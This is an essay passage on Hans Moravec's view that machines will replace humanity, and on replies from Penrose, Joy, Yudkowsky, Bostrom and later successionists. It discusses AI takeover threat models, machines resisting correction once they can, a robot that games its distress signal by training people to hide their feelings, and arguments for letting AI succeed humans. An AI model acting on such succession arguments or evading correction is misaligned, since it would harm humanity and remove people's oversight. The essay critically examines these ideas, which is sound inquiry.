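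Fernhout accepted that machines would begin as a child species of ours but thought the analogy soon failed. A person lives for 120 years at most, whereas a species has no fixed lifespan. Many species have survived after giving rise to new ones, often outlasting them. Brown bears, for example, still greatly outnumber polar bears, which descended from bears much like them. He added that loving a child does not make a parent less keen to live.

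He also doubted that greater intelligence makes other creatures obsolete. His example was the hydra, a brainless pond animal about five millimetres long that has been around for at least tens of millions of years. Intelligent machines would have little reason to exterminate it. In his worst case, people in the year 10,000 live in a machine civilisation as cockroaches live in our cities, and the machines occasionally use pest control against them. But he admitted that people might compete with machines for more resources than hydras would. People need a lot of farmland, while a hydra can live in a ditch, so people would be more likely to get in the way.

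### Would the machines keep our values?

In *Robot* (1999), Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would come to share our goals and values. If they did, something we care about would survive even if we did not.

In *After Life*, Moravec suggested one way to give a machine a value. A robot would keep a rough model of what the people around it were feeling. Whenever the model showed distress, the robot's conditioning system would get a "trouble" message, as it would after a collision, so in time the robot would learn to behave kindly.

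But the robot could also reduce the number of trouble messages by avoiding unhappy people or training them to hide their feelings. Some children learn to do this too, but most already feel something when another person cries, because they have the same kind of body and have been hurt themselves. Engineers have to supply the feelings that parents build on. Fernhout similarly wrote that machines would not think or feel as we do, if only because they would face different problems in staying alive.

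Today's AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which gives them a great deal of information about what people value. Moravec did not foresee this advantage, but understanding people's values is different from sharing them, just as a successful swindler has to understand what his victims care about without caring about it himself.

The machines would also have to pass our values on. If each generation kept 99% of the values of the one before, the hundredth would have about 37% of ours. Machines that redesigned themselves every year would reach the hundredth generation in a century, while humans would take about 2,500 years.

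Human values also change. A first-century Roman would be shocked that we have abandoned his gods and abolished slavery, and few of us think we should have kept either for his sake. Moravec could fairly say that nobody is entitled to descendants who agree with them. But we can still understand a Roman's letter about his daughter's death, because we have much the same needs and attachments. Machines would keep these only if someone built them in and competition did not then remove them.

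Moravec (1986) argued in *Dualism Through Reductionism* that anything that is to survive for long must change "in directions not of your own choosing", because its competitors keep improving. Over time it loses its original character and ends up in a form it could have reached from many different starting points. He concluded that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on alone or together with uploaded people, because either way the result will be "shaped by the universe and not by ourselves".

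This conflicts with his hope that the machines will carry our values. If a civilisation founded by octopuses would end up just like one founded by us, our descendants would have nothing in particular to thank us for. It also conflicts with the end of *Mind Children*, where Moravec wrote that evolution had been blind until now but that we can choose goals and "guide the watchmaker's hand". If we can choose the goals, we have reason to choose them carefully.

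### Death and disaster

In 1978 Moravec asked readers to rejoice in a robust culture because they would die anyway. He returned to the subject of death in *Mind Children*, where he regretted that too many of our "hard-earned" mental achievements die with us. When an experienced doctor dies, forty years of judgement are lost, whereas a machine could copy its judgement to its successors.

This is a good reason to want better ways of preserving what people know, but not a reason to prefer mechanical successors to human ones. Everyone now alive will die whether humanity lasts another million years or robots replace it. The difference is whether there will be other people afterwards, and we cannot judge whether that matters from our own mortality.

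Moravec also welcomed the machines because a larger civilisation would be safer from disaster. If ten settlements, for example, each have a 1% chance of destruction in a given century, and the dangers are independent, the chance of losing all ten in that century is one in 10²⁰. But machines that share software share its faults, so the dangers to their settlements might not be independent.

Fernhout worried in particular that the machines might exterminate us and then quickly die out themselves, leaving the universe without either. Hydra have lasted for tens of millions of years, but nobody can know that a new kind of machine could last that long.

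Even a very durable machine civilisation might not include any of us, and Moravec wanted to be part of it. He called uploading his answer to the "annoying certainty" that machines would overtake us. In *After Life* he dreaded a long life spent "staring stupidly" at the machines while they explained their discoveries in baby talk.

### The robot surgeon

Moravec had the basic idea in high school. According to Platt, when another student insisted that no machine could ever be truly human, Moravec suggested replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job. He asked at what point the humanness would disappear.

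He turned this into the story of an operation, which he told in 1978 and again in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. The version in *After Life*, which he adapted from *Mind Children*, is the most detailed:

1. You are lying in an operating room, fully conscious, with your skull anaesthetised. Beside you is a computer as powerful as a brain but with no program to run.
2. A robot surgeon opens your skull and rests a hand on your brain. The hand contains microscopic instruments that map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and pick up the signals passing between the neurons.
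3. The surgeon writes a program that simulates the top layer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match almost perfectly.
4. You get a button. While you hold it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the layer's own signals and send those of the simulation to the rest of your brain. You press and release the button several times, and should feel no difference.
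5. Once you are satisfied, the surgeon connects the simulation permanently, cuts away the layer it has replaced and sucks out the cells.
6. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer. Eventually your skull is empty, although you have never lost consciousness or even your train of thought.
7. The surgeon lifts the hand out. Your old body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and dark you open your eyes in a new body, in the style, colour and material of your choice.

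If each layer were half a millimetre thick, a brain 15 centimetres deep would have about 300 layers. Anyone who thinks that the patient dies has to say when, and no single layer seems important enough. But the patient might disappear gradually, just as a man can go bald one hair at a time even though losing no single hair makes him bald.

The mathematician Roger Penrose thought that this could well happen. Reviewing *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990, he called the description of the operation one of Moravec's "more horrific passages". He wrote that a patient might easily fail to notice that a small part of the brain had stopped working. He argued that as the surgeon removed more, less of the person would be left to notice anything, and awareness would fade away whatever the computer did afterwards. Some real patients are unaware of a large loss, such as the few people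 blinded by brain damage who insist that they can still see.

Moravec's patient differs from them because the simulation keeps sending the right signals. If the simulation works, the patient will describe the surgeon's face correctly to the end. But if the simulation controls what the patient says, the patient will report "no difference" whether or not the computer has any experiences, so the button can only test whether the simulation behaves correctly.

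### Would the machines be conscious?

Moravec assumed that thought is computation and that whatever does the right computation is conscious. Penrose complained that Moravec never told readers this was controversial. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer might simulate a brain well enough to control a robot just as a person would, without being aware of anything. Penrose believed that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computation can reproduce, and that computers would therefore never truly understand anything and people would stay in charge.

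If Searle was right, Moravec's forecast could come true in every detail with no conscious being left to enjoy it. Penrose described this outcome as consciousness surrendering to the rule of "insentient robots". Penrose's own theory is more comforting, but it has become harder to believe as a forecast because he drew much of his case from mathematics, where AI systems now solve difficult problems. He could still deny that they understand their answers.

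Moravec replied to Penrose's next book with a mockingly titled review, *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995). On consciousness itself, he usually put the burden of proof on doubters. Platt reports him as asking how we can prove that a robot isn't conscious if it says that it is and behaves as if it were. We can't prove it either way. We could live with this uncertainty if we only wanted a robot to clean the house, but it matters a great deal if we mean to leave it the universe.

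### Is the copy you?

Even if the computer is conscious, it might be someone else. As Moravec stated the objection in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the copy may think it is me, but it is a "self-deluded imposter", and if making it destroyed the original, I am dead.

He thought that people who say this assume "body identity", the view that a person is the particular stuff that makes up their body. His alternative was "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and the process going on in their head and body, and survives if these continue. "The rest is mere jelly," he wrote. In *Mind Children* he supported this by pointing out that our bodies replace their atoms throughout our lives, yet we remain the same people.

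He tested the two views on an imaginary matter transmitter. It takes a person apart atom by atom and radios a description to a receiver, which builds an identical person from local atoms. On the body view this kills the person, while on the pattern view the person survives and travels with the signal. The pattern view also implies that if two receivers pick up the signal, both of the people they build are the original person.

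Moravec compared a person to the sentence "I am not jelly". There is only one message however many copies are printed, and it survives until the last copy is gone. Unlike messages, people keep changing, so two copies of a person gradually become different people. Nothing is lost if one copy is destroyed immediately, but killing either after both have lived for a year is murder. In between, the loss is a matter of degree, and a recent backup tape would save most of a person who died in an accident.

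This view is more consistent than it sounds. A sedative can make a patient forget the half hour before an operation, and we don't say the patient has died. If you were restored from a backup, losing the half hour since it was made might be no worse.

Most people would object if a scanner copied them without harming them and a technician then said that the copy was doing well and it was time to dispose of the original. Moravec explained that our instincts come from a time when each of us had only one copy, and that the fear is as unreasonable as a fear of flying. But we know that flying is safe because passengers arrive. The copy would report a safe arrival whether or not the original passenger had survived, so we could not learn from any number of successful trips whether to be afraid.

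The surgeon's gradual method is more persuasive than the scanner because it avoids having two versions of you at once. Moravec also proposed a method with a much weaker claim to preserve anyone. You would wear a computer, perhaps in a pair of glasses, that watched and listened for years until it could predict your every response and fool your friends on the telephone. When you died, it would move into a robot body and take over your life. Penrose objected that such a system had only collected a lot of information about you. Moravec's own theory supports the objection, since it requires the process in your head to continue, and a computer could imitate you perfectly without thinking as you do.

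Moravec followed the theory to stranger conclusions. A mathematician can rewrite a program beyond recognition without changing its results, so a person should survive similar treatment. A superintelligent reader might work out the future of someone described in a book, and that person would feel as real as ever. Perhaps the description would not even need a reader, since its consequences exist mathematically. He was "not prepared to take it any further for now". Going further would have removed a reason for uploading, because people who exist mathematically would survive whatever happened to their brains.

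The surgeon scene horrified the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who began *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with it. She saw Moravec's operation as a successor to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can think, one meant to show that a machine can hold a human mind. She blamed the idea on a habit of treating information as a bodiless fluid that can flow between materials without changing.

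In *Narratives of Artificial Life*, a chapter of the same book, Hayles found a similar habit in descriptions of Ray's evolving programs. The computer produced charts of how many programs there were of each length, but a promotional film showed the programs as antlike creatures in a landscape, so viewers saw bodies that did not exist. Moravec likewise dismissed the body as jelly and then gave his patient a shiny new body.

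Hayles's criticism does not prove that uploading is impossible, since a computer could simulate the body along with the brain. But Moravec said that an upload would need the constant illusion of a body to stay sane, which suggests that the body is more than jelly. Bess, in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, argues that an upload without a human body and a human social life might be conscious but would not be recognisably human. An essay in The New Atlantis compares uploading to a voodoo priest imprisoning a soul in a doll. Moravec himself put "dualism" in his title and admitted that his theory made the soul rather ethereal.

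Even if uploading worked, it might not preserve anyone for long. Moravec conceded that once uploads traded memories freely, personal death would still occur but would "lose its poignancy". In *Uploading*, Filiss quoted the passage in *Pigs in Cyberspace* where uploads end up no longer human, and commented, "So much, incidentally, for pattern-identity." Moravec could answer that children also turn into very different adults. But a child grows up with one continuous set of memories, which an upload would lack if it had sold or replaced most of its own.

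### Replaying the past

Moravec's last reassurance was for people who died before they could upload their minds, or who did not want to. He told Platt that robots were much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children were. He thought they would be interested in us as their origin, and that with enough computing power they could trace the movements of atoms backwards and rebuild our whole civilisation.

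Penrose called this "a total misconception", because nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough to calculate the past from it. Some of the necessary information has already left Earth. Light that reflected off your grandparents' faces in 1990 is now 36 light years away, and no machine leaving Earth today can catch up with it.

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec predicted that future minds would occasionally think about the human past, and that some would be so powerful that the people they thought about would be as alive as we are. Some of these replays would be accurate and others "artistically enhanced". Even if the minds gave the past only a tiny fraction of their attention, they would eventually replay all of human history many times.

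He concluded that we are almost certainly in such a replay now. If there is one original and *N* replays, and we are equally likely to be in any of them, the chance that we are in the original is 1/(*N* + 1), or one in a thousand with 999 replays. The formula is correct, but *N* is a guess. It is zero if future minds choose not to run replays, or if simulated people are not conscious. The argument also undermines its own evidence, because Moravec predicted powerful future minds from the history of computers in our world, and that history may be fabricated if our world is.

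Another problem with taking comfort in the replays is that most people leave few records, so a future mind would have to invent nearly all of their thoughts and memories. On Moravec's own theory, a different pattern is a different person, so an invented version of your great-grandmother would not be her.

An accurate replay might be worse. If the people in it are truly alive, every replay of history puts real victims through its plagues and wars. In *Mind Children* Moravec did imagine giving the dead a new life among the uploads, which would be better for them. But he said only that it "might be fun" for the machines to do this, so he gave little assurance that they would.

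### Who agreed to it?

Moravec's analogy between robots and children leaves out the people who never chose to be parents. Two people can decide to have a baby without asking their neighbours because the baby will not replace the neighbours, but Moravec's robots would replace everyone.

When Platt asked about the rights of people who did not want this kind of progress, Moravec answered that "they'll get used to it!" and that they would be astronomically rich. He said nobody would force the machines on them. They could choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and so on up to a robot that loves them and tells them when they are wrong.

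Buying a cleaning robot does not mean agreeing to the end of humanity, any more than buying a car in 1950 meant agreeing to climate change. People who never buy a robot would face the same future. Moravec also believed that any society that refused the machines would lose to its competitors, so adopting them is hard to describe as a free choice.

Far fewer people build such machines than would have to live with them. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, reports that at a recent Silicon Valley dinner where everyone at the table worked in AI, the host congratulated his guests on being the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

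Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to Platt. Weizenbaum had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, so he probably did not make the comparison lightly. The comparison is unfair to Moravec's intentions, since he wanted to support everyone in comfort and did not propose to harm anybody. But even a gentle book can persuade people that it is right for a superior kind of being to replace an inferior one, and Weizenbaum may have had this danger in mind.

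The novelist Vernor Vinge told Platt that Moravec was beyond the "wildest extremes" of other technological optimists, and quickly added that he meant it as praise. Moravec admired Vinge in turn. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* he described a character from Vinge's *True Names*, an old woman with dementia who writes programs to replace each ability as she loses it and hopes to finish before she dies. She is easier to sympathise with than Moravec's surgical patient, because she is trying to keep what she already has.

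One of Moravec's reasons for welcoming the machines did not depend on anyone's survival, because it was about what is good. He asked Platt whether we really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and said that the machines would have far more interesting stories. The argument assumes that machines can find things interesting, so Searle's doubt applies here too. It also does not explain why the new stories require the human ones to stop, and most people are quite attached to their own lives.

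Moravec thought he had little influence over any of this, and said that people like him were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". Fernhout took his own part more seriously. In 1988, at a workshop partly sponsored by the Army, he presented a computer simulation of vicious robots that could repair and copy themselves, and explained that cooperative ones were much harder to make. Someone from the Army patted him on the back and told him to keep up the good work. Fernhout stopped working on the code and went into organic farming and solar energy, among other things. Moravec carried on, and at the end of his interview with Platt he called pushing towards "expanded possibilities" by far the most productive use of his time. It could be productive only if he had some influence on the outcome, and in that case the people affected were entitled to a better answer than that they would get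 used to it.

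## Why did writers on AI risk argue against him?

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across Moravec's *Robot* in the late 1990s. He shared its most disturbing passages with his friends to see how they reacted, then flew to Los Angeles to talk to Danny Hillis, who built supercomputers. Hillis told him that people would merge with robots gradually and would get used to it. Joy was still uneasy, and he explained why in Wired magazine in April 2000.

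Most writers who warned about AI in these years accepted much of Moravec's forecast, including that machines could overtake us, perhaps within decades, but they rejected his reasons for not minding this. Joy quoted Moravec directly. Nick Bostrom cited him to support the view that human-level AI is feasible, but criticised in general terms the kind of future Moravec described. Kevin Warwick and Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked similar beliefs without targeting Moravec.

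### Would the robots really be our children?

Joy expected the computers of 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough "to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, had predicted that people would become nearly immortal by merging with machines. Joy thought that a robot's existence would be nothing like a human one, so robots "would in no sense be our children". He also doubted that people who moved their minds into machines would still be themselves, or even human.

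Joy gave little argument for this. *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a reply that reprints his essay in full, argues that an atom-by-atom copy of a person would be as human as a baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an artificial origin makes a person inhuman, but Moravec's robots would not be copies of anybody, and he expected even uploaded people to replace their human parts until nothing recognisable was left. If Moravec was right, Joy's description fits the distant future better than the word "children" does.

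### Could people give up the research?

Joy worried most about things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but a single self-copying robot, engineered germ or molecule-sized machine could become millions. Building an atomic bomb also takes scarce materials and large plants, whereas Joy feared that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) would take only knowledge, which a small group could acquire. He also feared that companies would develop all three for profit. He had learned from 20 years of trying to make computers more reliable that people overestimate their ability to design things.

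Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous ones. Joy replied that it might attack living things, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. People could also escape into space, but most would have to stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. He concluded that the "only realistic alternative" was relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by giving up the search for certain kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would have to check laboratories and computer networks, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and expose colleagues who broke it.

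So far Joy has been only half right about AI. Companies train the most capable systems in enormous data centres, so a small group cannot build one from knowledge alone. But anyone who steals a finished system can copy it.

Joy's example of successful relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. The example is weaker than he claimed, because the Soviet Union broke the treaty that followed. But his explanation of the decision is a good answer to Moravec's argument that a country that stops alone will lose to its rivals. According to Joy, the United States realised that such weapons would be hard to invent but easy to duplicate, so its own inventions could end up with hostile governments and terrorists. A leading country can be safer if nobody invents a technology, even one it would have had first. This gives the leader a selfish reason to stop, though only if its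 rivals would struggle to invent the technology by themselves.

Kurzweil replied that a broad ban would deprive people of cures and drive the research underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. He preferred to give up a few specific things, such as machines that can copy themselves in the wild. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, thought Joy had left out society. They pointed to the public's resistance to genetically modified food, which had slowed an industry that had seemed unstoppable. This is a useful correction, but refusing to buy a product would not stop a robot company from outbidding people for land.

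*Bill Joy's Fears*, a premise-by-premise reply to Joy, objects that the modern economy seems to need every worker it can get. That described the United States well in 2000, when unemployment was about 4%. But Joy and Moravec were discussing machines that could do all of the work, and a shortage of workers gives companies more reason to build them.

Not all the replies were hostile. Sawyer (2015), in *Bill Joy, 15 years on*, reposted his March 2000 response from The Globe and Mail, and a reader commented that Sawyer had agreed with Joy about the dangers of AI. Muehlhauser and Helm later listed Joy's essay with work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky to support the claim that a self-improving AI with different goals from ours could be disastrous. But Joy wrote much more about copying than about goals. He thought the robots might replace us but did not explain why they would want anything we would object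 to.

### Would intelligent machines leave us in peace?

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, had published a blunter warning in *March of the Machines* (1997). He pictured the year 2050 with machines in charge and human beings labouring for them. He argued that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that machines will probably become more intelligent than people and so dominate them. Like Moravec, he built robots. Those in his laboratory were small wheeled machines that learned to avoid obstacles.

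Warwick's argument is incomplete, because being able to dominate someone is different from wanting to. People dominate cattle because they want beef and milk. Moravec thought engineers could build robots that enjoyed serving us. Warwick's comparison with animals does not rule this out, since nobody designed human beings to enjoy serving cattle.

Yudkowsky gave a reason why machines might destroy us without wanting to dominate anyone. He used his favourite example, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, in an exchange published by the economist Bryan Caplan. The machine would not hate people, but it could turn their atoms into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean making fewer. In his point-by-point reply, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs would not be "automatically nice".

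This is close to Moravec's own account of a free market, in which robot industries bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford to live. In both cases we die because machines have a more profitable use for what keeps us alive. Moravec described a danger from a whole industry, which taxes might control, whereas Yudkowsky described a single machine that might be too powerful to tax.

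Warwick hoped that people could keep up with machines by upgrading themselves, and he experimented on his own body. In 1998 a doctor put a chip in his arm that opened doors and switched on lights, and in 2002 surgeons connected 100 electrodes to a nerve in the same arm. Moravec had offered much the same advice in 1978, though he looked forward to the future that Warwick dreaded.

### Would a wiser machine be a kinder one?

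Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructed an argument he had believed in 1997, when he was still a teenager. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility cannot affect what we should do. We can write this as

expected value of an action = *p* × *U* + (1 − *p*) × 0

where *p* is the chance that life has meaning and *U* is what the action is worth if it does. The last term is always zero, so we should act as if life had meaning. People have argued about what that meaning is for thousands of years without settling it, so we should build a superintelligence to find out. If it then wiped out humanity, that would have to be the right thing to do.

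The mistake is to assume that a machine that discovers what is right will do it. Yudkowsky had thought of "should" as a force that would move any mind that understood it. The formula itself is harmless. As he later noted, the last term would also drop out if every outcome were worth 100.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, recalled a debate in about 1997 or 1998 over whether people could defend themselves against hostile nanotechnology. Some optimists trusted in impregnable walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and during the argument he noticed for the first time that everyone might die. But he did not yet reconsider his plans. He decided that AI must come as fast as possible so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to do what he already intended.

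In December 1998, members of the Extropians mailing list, where many transhumanists met, discussed whether superintelligent beings would behave morally. Yudkowsky expected them to be bound by any correct moral reasoning. Another member replied that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent being might well recognise the difference between good and bad, but that whether it would be motivated to act on it was another question. Yudkowsky came to agree in the early 2000s, after he had cofounded an institute to build superintelligence quickly. The institute turned to making AI safe.

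Moravec did not make the young Yudkowsky's mistake, or at least did not depend on it. He thought robots would become decent because engineers would give them conditioning modules, because they would learn from us and because a good reputation would benefit them. When Yudkowsky later criticised him by name, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he disputed Moravec's dates for AI. In an imaginary conversation set in 1988, he told Moravec that a computer program and a brain would use computing power too differently for an estimate of the brain's capacity to reveal when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky's work on values still matters to Moravec's case because Yudkowsky went on to ask how much of our morality a machine would have to inherit.

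### What if one value went missing?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky answers people who are happy to leave the universe to strange new minds. He imagines one of them accusing him of bigotry for wanting to bind the future to the prejudices of "four-limbed Squishy Things". He replies that he would love a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand. But he thinks we will get one only if its makers inherit human values in detail, including the values we use to judge and improve our other values. Otherwise, he thinks the future will contain "almost nothing of worth".

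Yudkowsky supported this by imagining minds that each lacked one human value. A mind with all our values except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feeling of having helped a friend but not care whether the friend existed. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so that nobody enjoyed them, though he was not sure this was possible.

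Boredom is his best example, because it seems like something any intelligent being would need. An animal that never tried new foods might miss a better one. But a machine could explore for as long as exploring was useful and then stop. Suppose it can choose among 1,000 activities, takes a day to learn how good each one is, and expects to last a million days. It can try them all in 1,000 days and spend the other 999,000, or 99.9% of its life, repeating the best. Moravec had asked whether we wanted more of "the same old human soap opera", but a machine without boredom might be content with even less variety.

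How much we lose when a value is missing depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things make a future worthwhile and a machine cares about only nine. Because its resources are limited, it has no reason to spend any on the tenth. If the values add up, the future is still about 90% as good. If they multiply, like the length and width of a field, it is worth nothing. Consciousness probably multiplies, since a joke has no value if nobody is aware of it. A world without music would be poorer but could still be very good, so music probably doesn't multiply. Yudkowsky accepted that losing a value would not always be fatal, but he argued that losing any one of several would be, and that a machine's designers would have to avoid all of those losses.

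His conclusion also depends on how much power one set of values has. People disagree about what matters, but we do not usually fear that our neighbours' tastes will make the world worthless, because no neighbour can rearrange the whole world to suit them. A single superintelligence might be able to. Moravec expected a great many machines with different constitutions, so one designer's omission would be less likely to ruin everything. But in the future he described, competition would decide which constitutions spread, and boredom or friendship would survive only if they helped machines compete.

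### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

Bostrom took up this problem in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He was arguing against the comfortable belief that evolution naturally leads to higher and better forms of life. Looking back, it may seem to have done so, but this is weak evidence, because only a planet where evolution had produced intelligent beings would have anyone to look back. He described two ways in which evolution could go on producing ever more capable minds and still end badly. In the first, uploads disappear by contracting out their thinking:

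1. Uploads can copy themselves quickly, so the most productive kinds soon outnumber the rest.
2. Engineers learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds.
3. An upload can then save money by hiring a specialised module instead of using its own, much as a small company hires an accountant.
4. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more. Minds organised in the human way become too expensive to run.
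5. The modules that remain may not be joined together in a way that produces consciousness.
6. The economy might then go on inventing and building with no conscious being in it.

Each step except the fifth resembles something in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. Moravec was untroubled because he thought something better would replace the uploads, but Bostrom asked whether there would be anyone to replace them at all. He returned to the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), comparing a society with no one in it to "a Disneyland without children".

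Moravec's theory that whatever does the right computation is conscious doesn't answer this objection, because the modules would do a different computation. A company's payroll software and its delivery schedule may work well together without forming a mind. But a mind that can reflect on its own thinking may do some jobs better, and if so, competition would preserve it. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to say which outcome is more likely.

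In Bostrom's second story, the minds stay conscious but have no time for anything except work. People enjoy jokes, dancing, friendship and art for their own sake, but a mind that did without them could put all its resources into growth. Some of these pleasures may have survived among our ancestors because they were useful for showing off. A peacock's heavy tail shows a peahen that he is healthy enough to carry it, and witty conversation may show off a person's abilities in a similar way. If digital minds could prove their abilities with less effort, perhaps by letting a trusted inspector test them, jokes would no longer be useful for this.

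The workers might still be happy, because a mind that enjoys drudgery will probably outwork one that hates it. Hanson expected something like this of the uploads he described. But the workers would stay happy only as long as their happiness was profitable. Bostrom claimed only that we can't count on evolution to prevent either scenario, not that either would happen.

Bostrom proposed changing which kinds of minds succeed. A government could tax minds that only work and expand, and use the money to support minds whose lives are worth living. The tax would have to cover everyone, or the minds that only work and expand would outgrow the rest wherever it didn't apply. Bostrom therefore concluded that only a singleton could do it.

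A singleton would have serious drawbacks. If it turned cruel, nobody could leave it and no rival could replace it. It would also have to know which minds were conscious to tax the right ones, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Above all, it would need good values, because its mistakes would apply everywhere. Bostrom's solution to competition therefore brings back Yudkowsky's problem. *Superintelligence* gives much more space to that danger than to competition, describing how one machine could get far ahead of everyone else and become a singleton with the wrong goals.

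### Did Moravec already have an answer?

Moravec had anticipated much of this. In a passage from *Robot* that Joy quoted, he described how dangerous a human could be "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot". He proposed taxes to support people and laws built into the robot companies, and he wanted to send anyone who became too powerful into space. Joy quoted the tax proposal and mentioned the laws but left out the exile, so Moravec seemed more careless to Joy's readers than he does in his own essays.

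Even a temporary refuge could be worth a great deal. If ten billion people at a time lived on Earth for another thousand years, each for 80 years on average, that would make about 125 billion lives, slightly more than the usual estimate of how many people have ever been born. Moravec thought taxes might support us "perhaps for a long while", and a critic who treats anything short of permanent safety as failure undervalues that time.

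The critics had little to say about the taxes. Kulveit and colleagues later made the stronger case that people who no longer work may lose control of the government that supports them. On the laws, Joy's experience with unreliable software is relevant but not decisive, since engineers correct most faults after finding them. Moravec expected people to correct robot companies this way over a long period of tuning. Yudkowsky would answer that people can correct a machine only while it cannot stop them. If machines improve slowly, people may find most of the missing values in time, but if one improves very suddenly, they might not get the chance to correct even the first serious omission.

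Bostrom's argument most weakens the case for exile. Moravec would send the most ambitious minds to a place with no taxes or police and enormous room to grow, and those are the conditions in which Bostrom expected competition to destroy what we value. Exile would keep Earth peaceful for a while by giving up control of almost everything else.

Moravec also thought that these protections would eventually fail, so his critics did not have to prove it. He still needed a reason to believe that the machines' future would be good after we had gone. Yudkowsky and Bostrom showed that intelligence and competition do not provide that reason. They did not show that the future would be worthless, and Yudkowsky's claim of "almost nothing of worth" is much stronger than his examples justify.

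One can therefore take the danger seriously and still hope for good successors. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel does so in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He agrees that superintelligent AI has a significant chance of causing our extinction, but thinks it might also preserve much of what is valuable in humanity and be "our worthy descendants". He wants people to design it to be humble, cautious and willing to act together with others. Such a machine would struggle on Moravec's frontier, where a cautious Ex with greedy neighbours would have to become less cautious or risk being eaten.

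## Who has defended machine succession since?

Schwitzgebel would accept machines as our descendants only if people designed them very carefully. Others have accepted machine successors under much less demanding conditions. Their view, now often called "successionism", can mean that machines are bound to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, that letting them do so would not be wrong, or that it would be good. Moravec believed all three, but he also wanted taxes to support people and laws to protect the Earth for as long as possible. Later defenders have mostly accepted his conclusion without these safeguards.

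### De Garis and the war over the machines

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who worked on artificial brains in Japan, the United States and China, shared much of Moravec's forecast but thought people would fight over whether to build the machines. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he called them "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He predicted that a war between "Cosmists", who would want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who would want to stop them, would kill billions of people, probably late this century.

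In de Garis's account, the war could start even if neither side were bloodthirsty. Terrans would know that no human army could defeat a finished artilect, so they would have to strike before anyone built one. Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves. His predicted death toll is more doubtful, because he extended the trend in deaths from major wars, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War did.

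De Garis dreaded the war but sided with the Cosmists. His argument rests on the machines' own worth. He thought an artilect might be a trillion trillion times as capable as a human being, and a Cosmist could conclude that a single one mattered more than our whole species. But capability is a poor measure of worth, since a phone can multiply numbers billions of times faster than its owner and still matters less.

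De Garis rejected Moravec's pension and protected Earth because he did not trust artilects to respect either. He thought they might care as little about us as we do about insects. Moravec told Platt that people who disliked the machines would get used to them, but de Garis thought many would rather die fighting. So far, opponents of AI have mostly signed petitions and lobbied politicians.

### Page and the charge of "speciesism"

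At a party in California's Napa Valley in 2015, Google cofounder Larry Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, described the conversation in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page said the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds run free. Elon Musk kept asking why Page was so sure these minds wouldn't destroy everything we care about. Page called Musk "speciesist", meaning that he treated some forms of life as inferior merely because they were made of silicon.

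Page has not published his own version. Tegmark was also not a neutral witness, because Musk had given $10 million that year for research grants run by Tegmark's institute.

The philosopher Peter Singer had made the word "speciesism" well known in the 1970s. He argued that an animal's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a human being. By the same principle, if machines can suffer, humans and machines must not ignore each other's suffering. Page's charge therefore supports kindness to machines, but it doesn't show that they may replace us, because we can stop harming others without giving them what we have.

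Page based his defense of machine succession on the machines' worth and on his confidence that free minds would turn out well. Moravec trusted such minds less, so he wanted the law built into every robot company on Earth.

### Sutton's argument from inevitability

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is the later defender closest to Moravec. He shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error from rewards. His slide deck *Creating Human-level AI* includes Moravec's 1998 chart of computing power. In a 2023 talk in Shanghai called *AI Succession*, he quoted the passage in which Moravec advises us to give the machines every advantage and then bow out. Sutton has usually been more guarded in his own words.

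In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued in four steps that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
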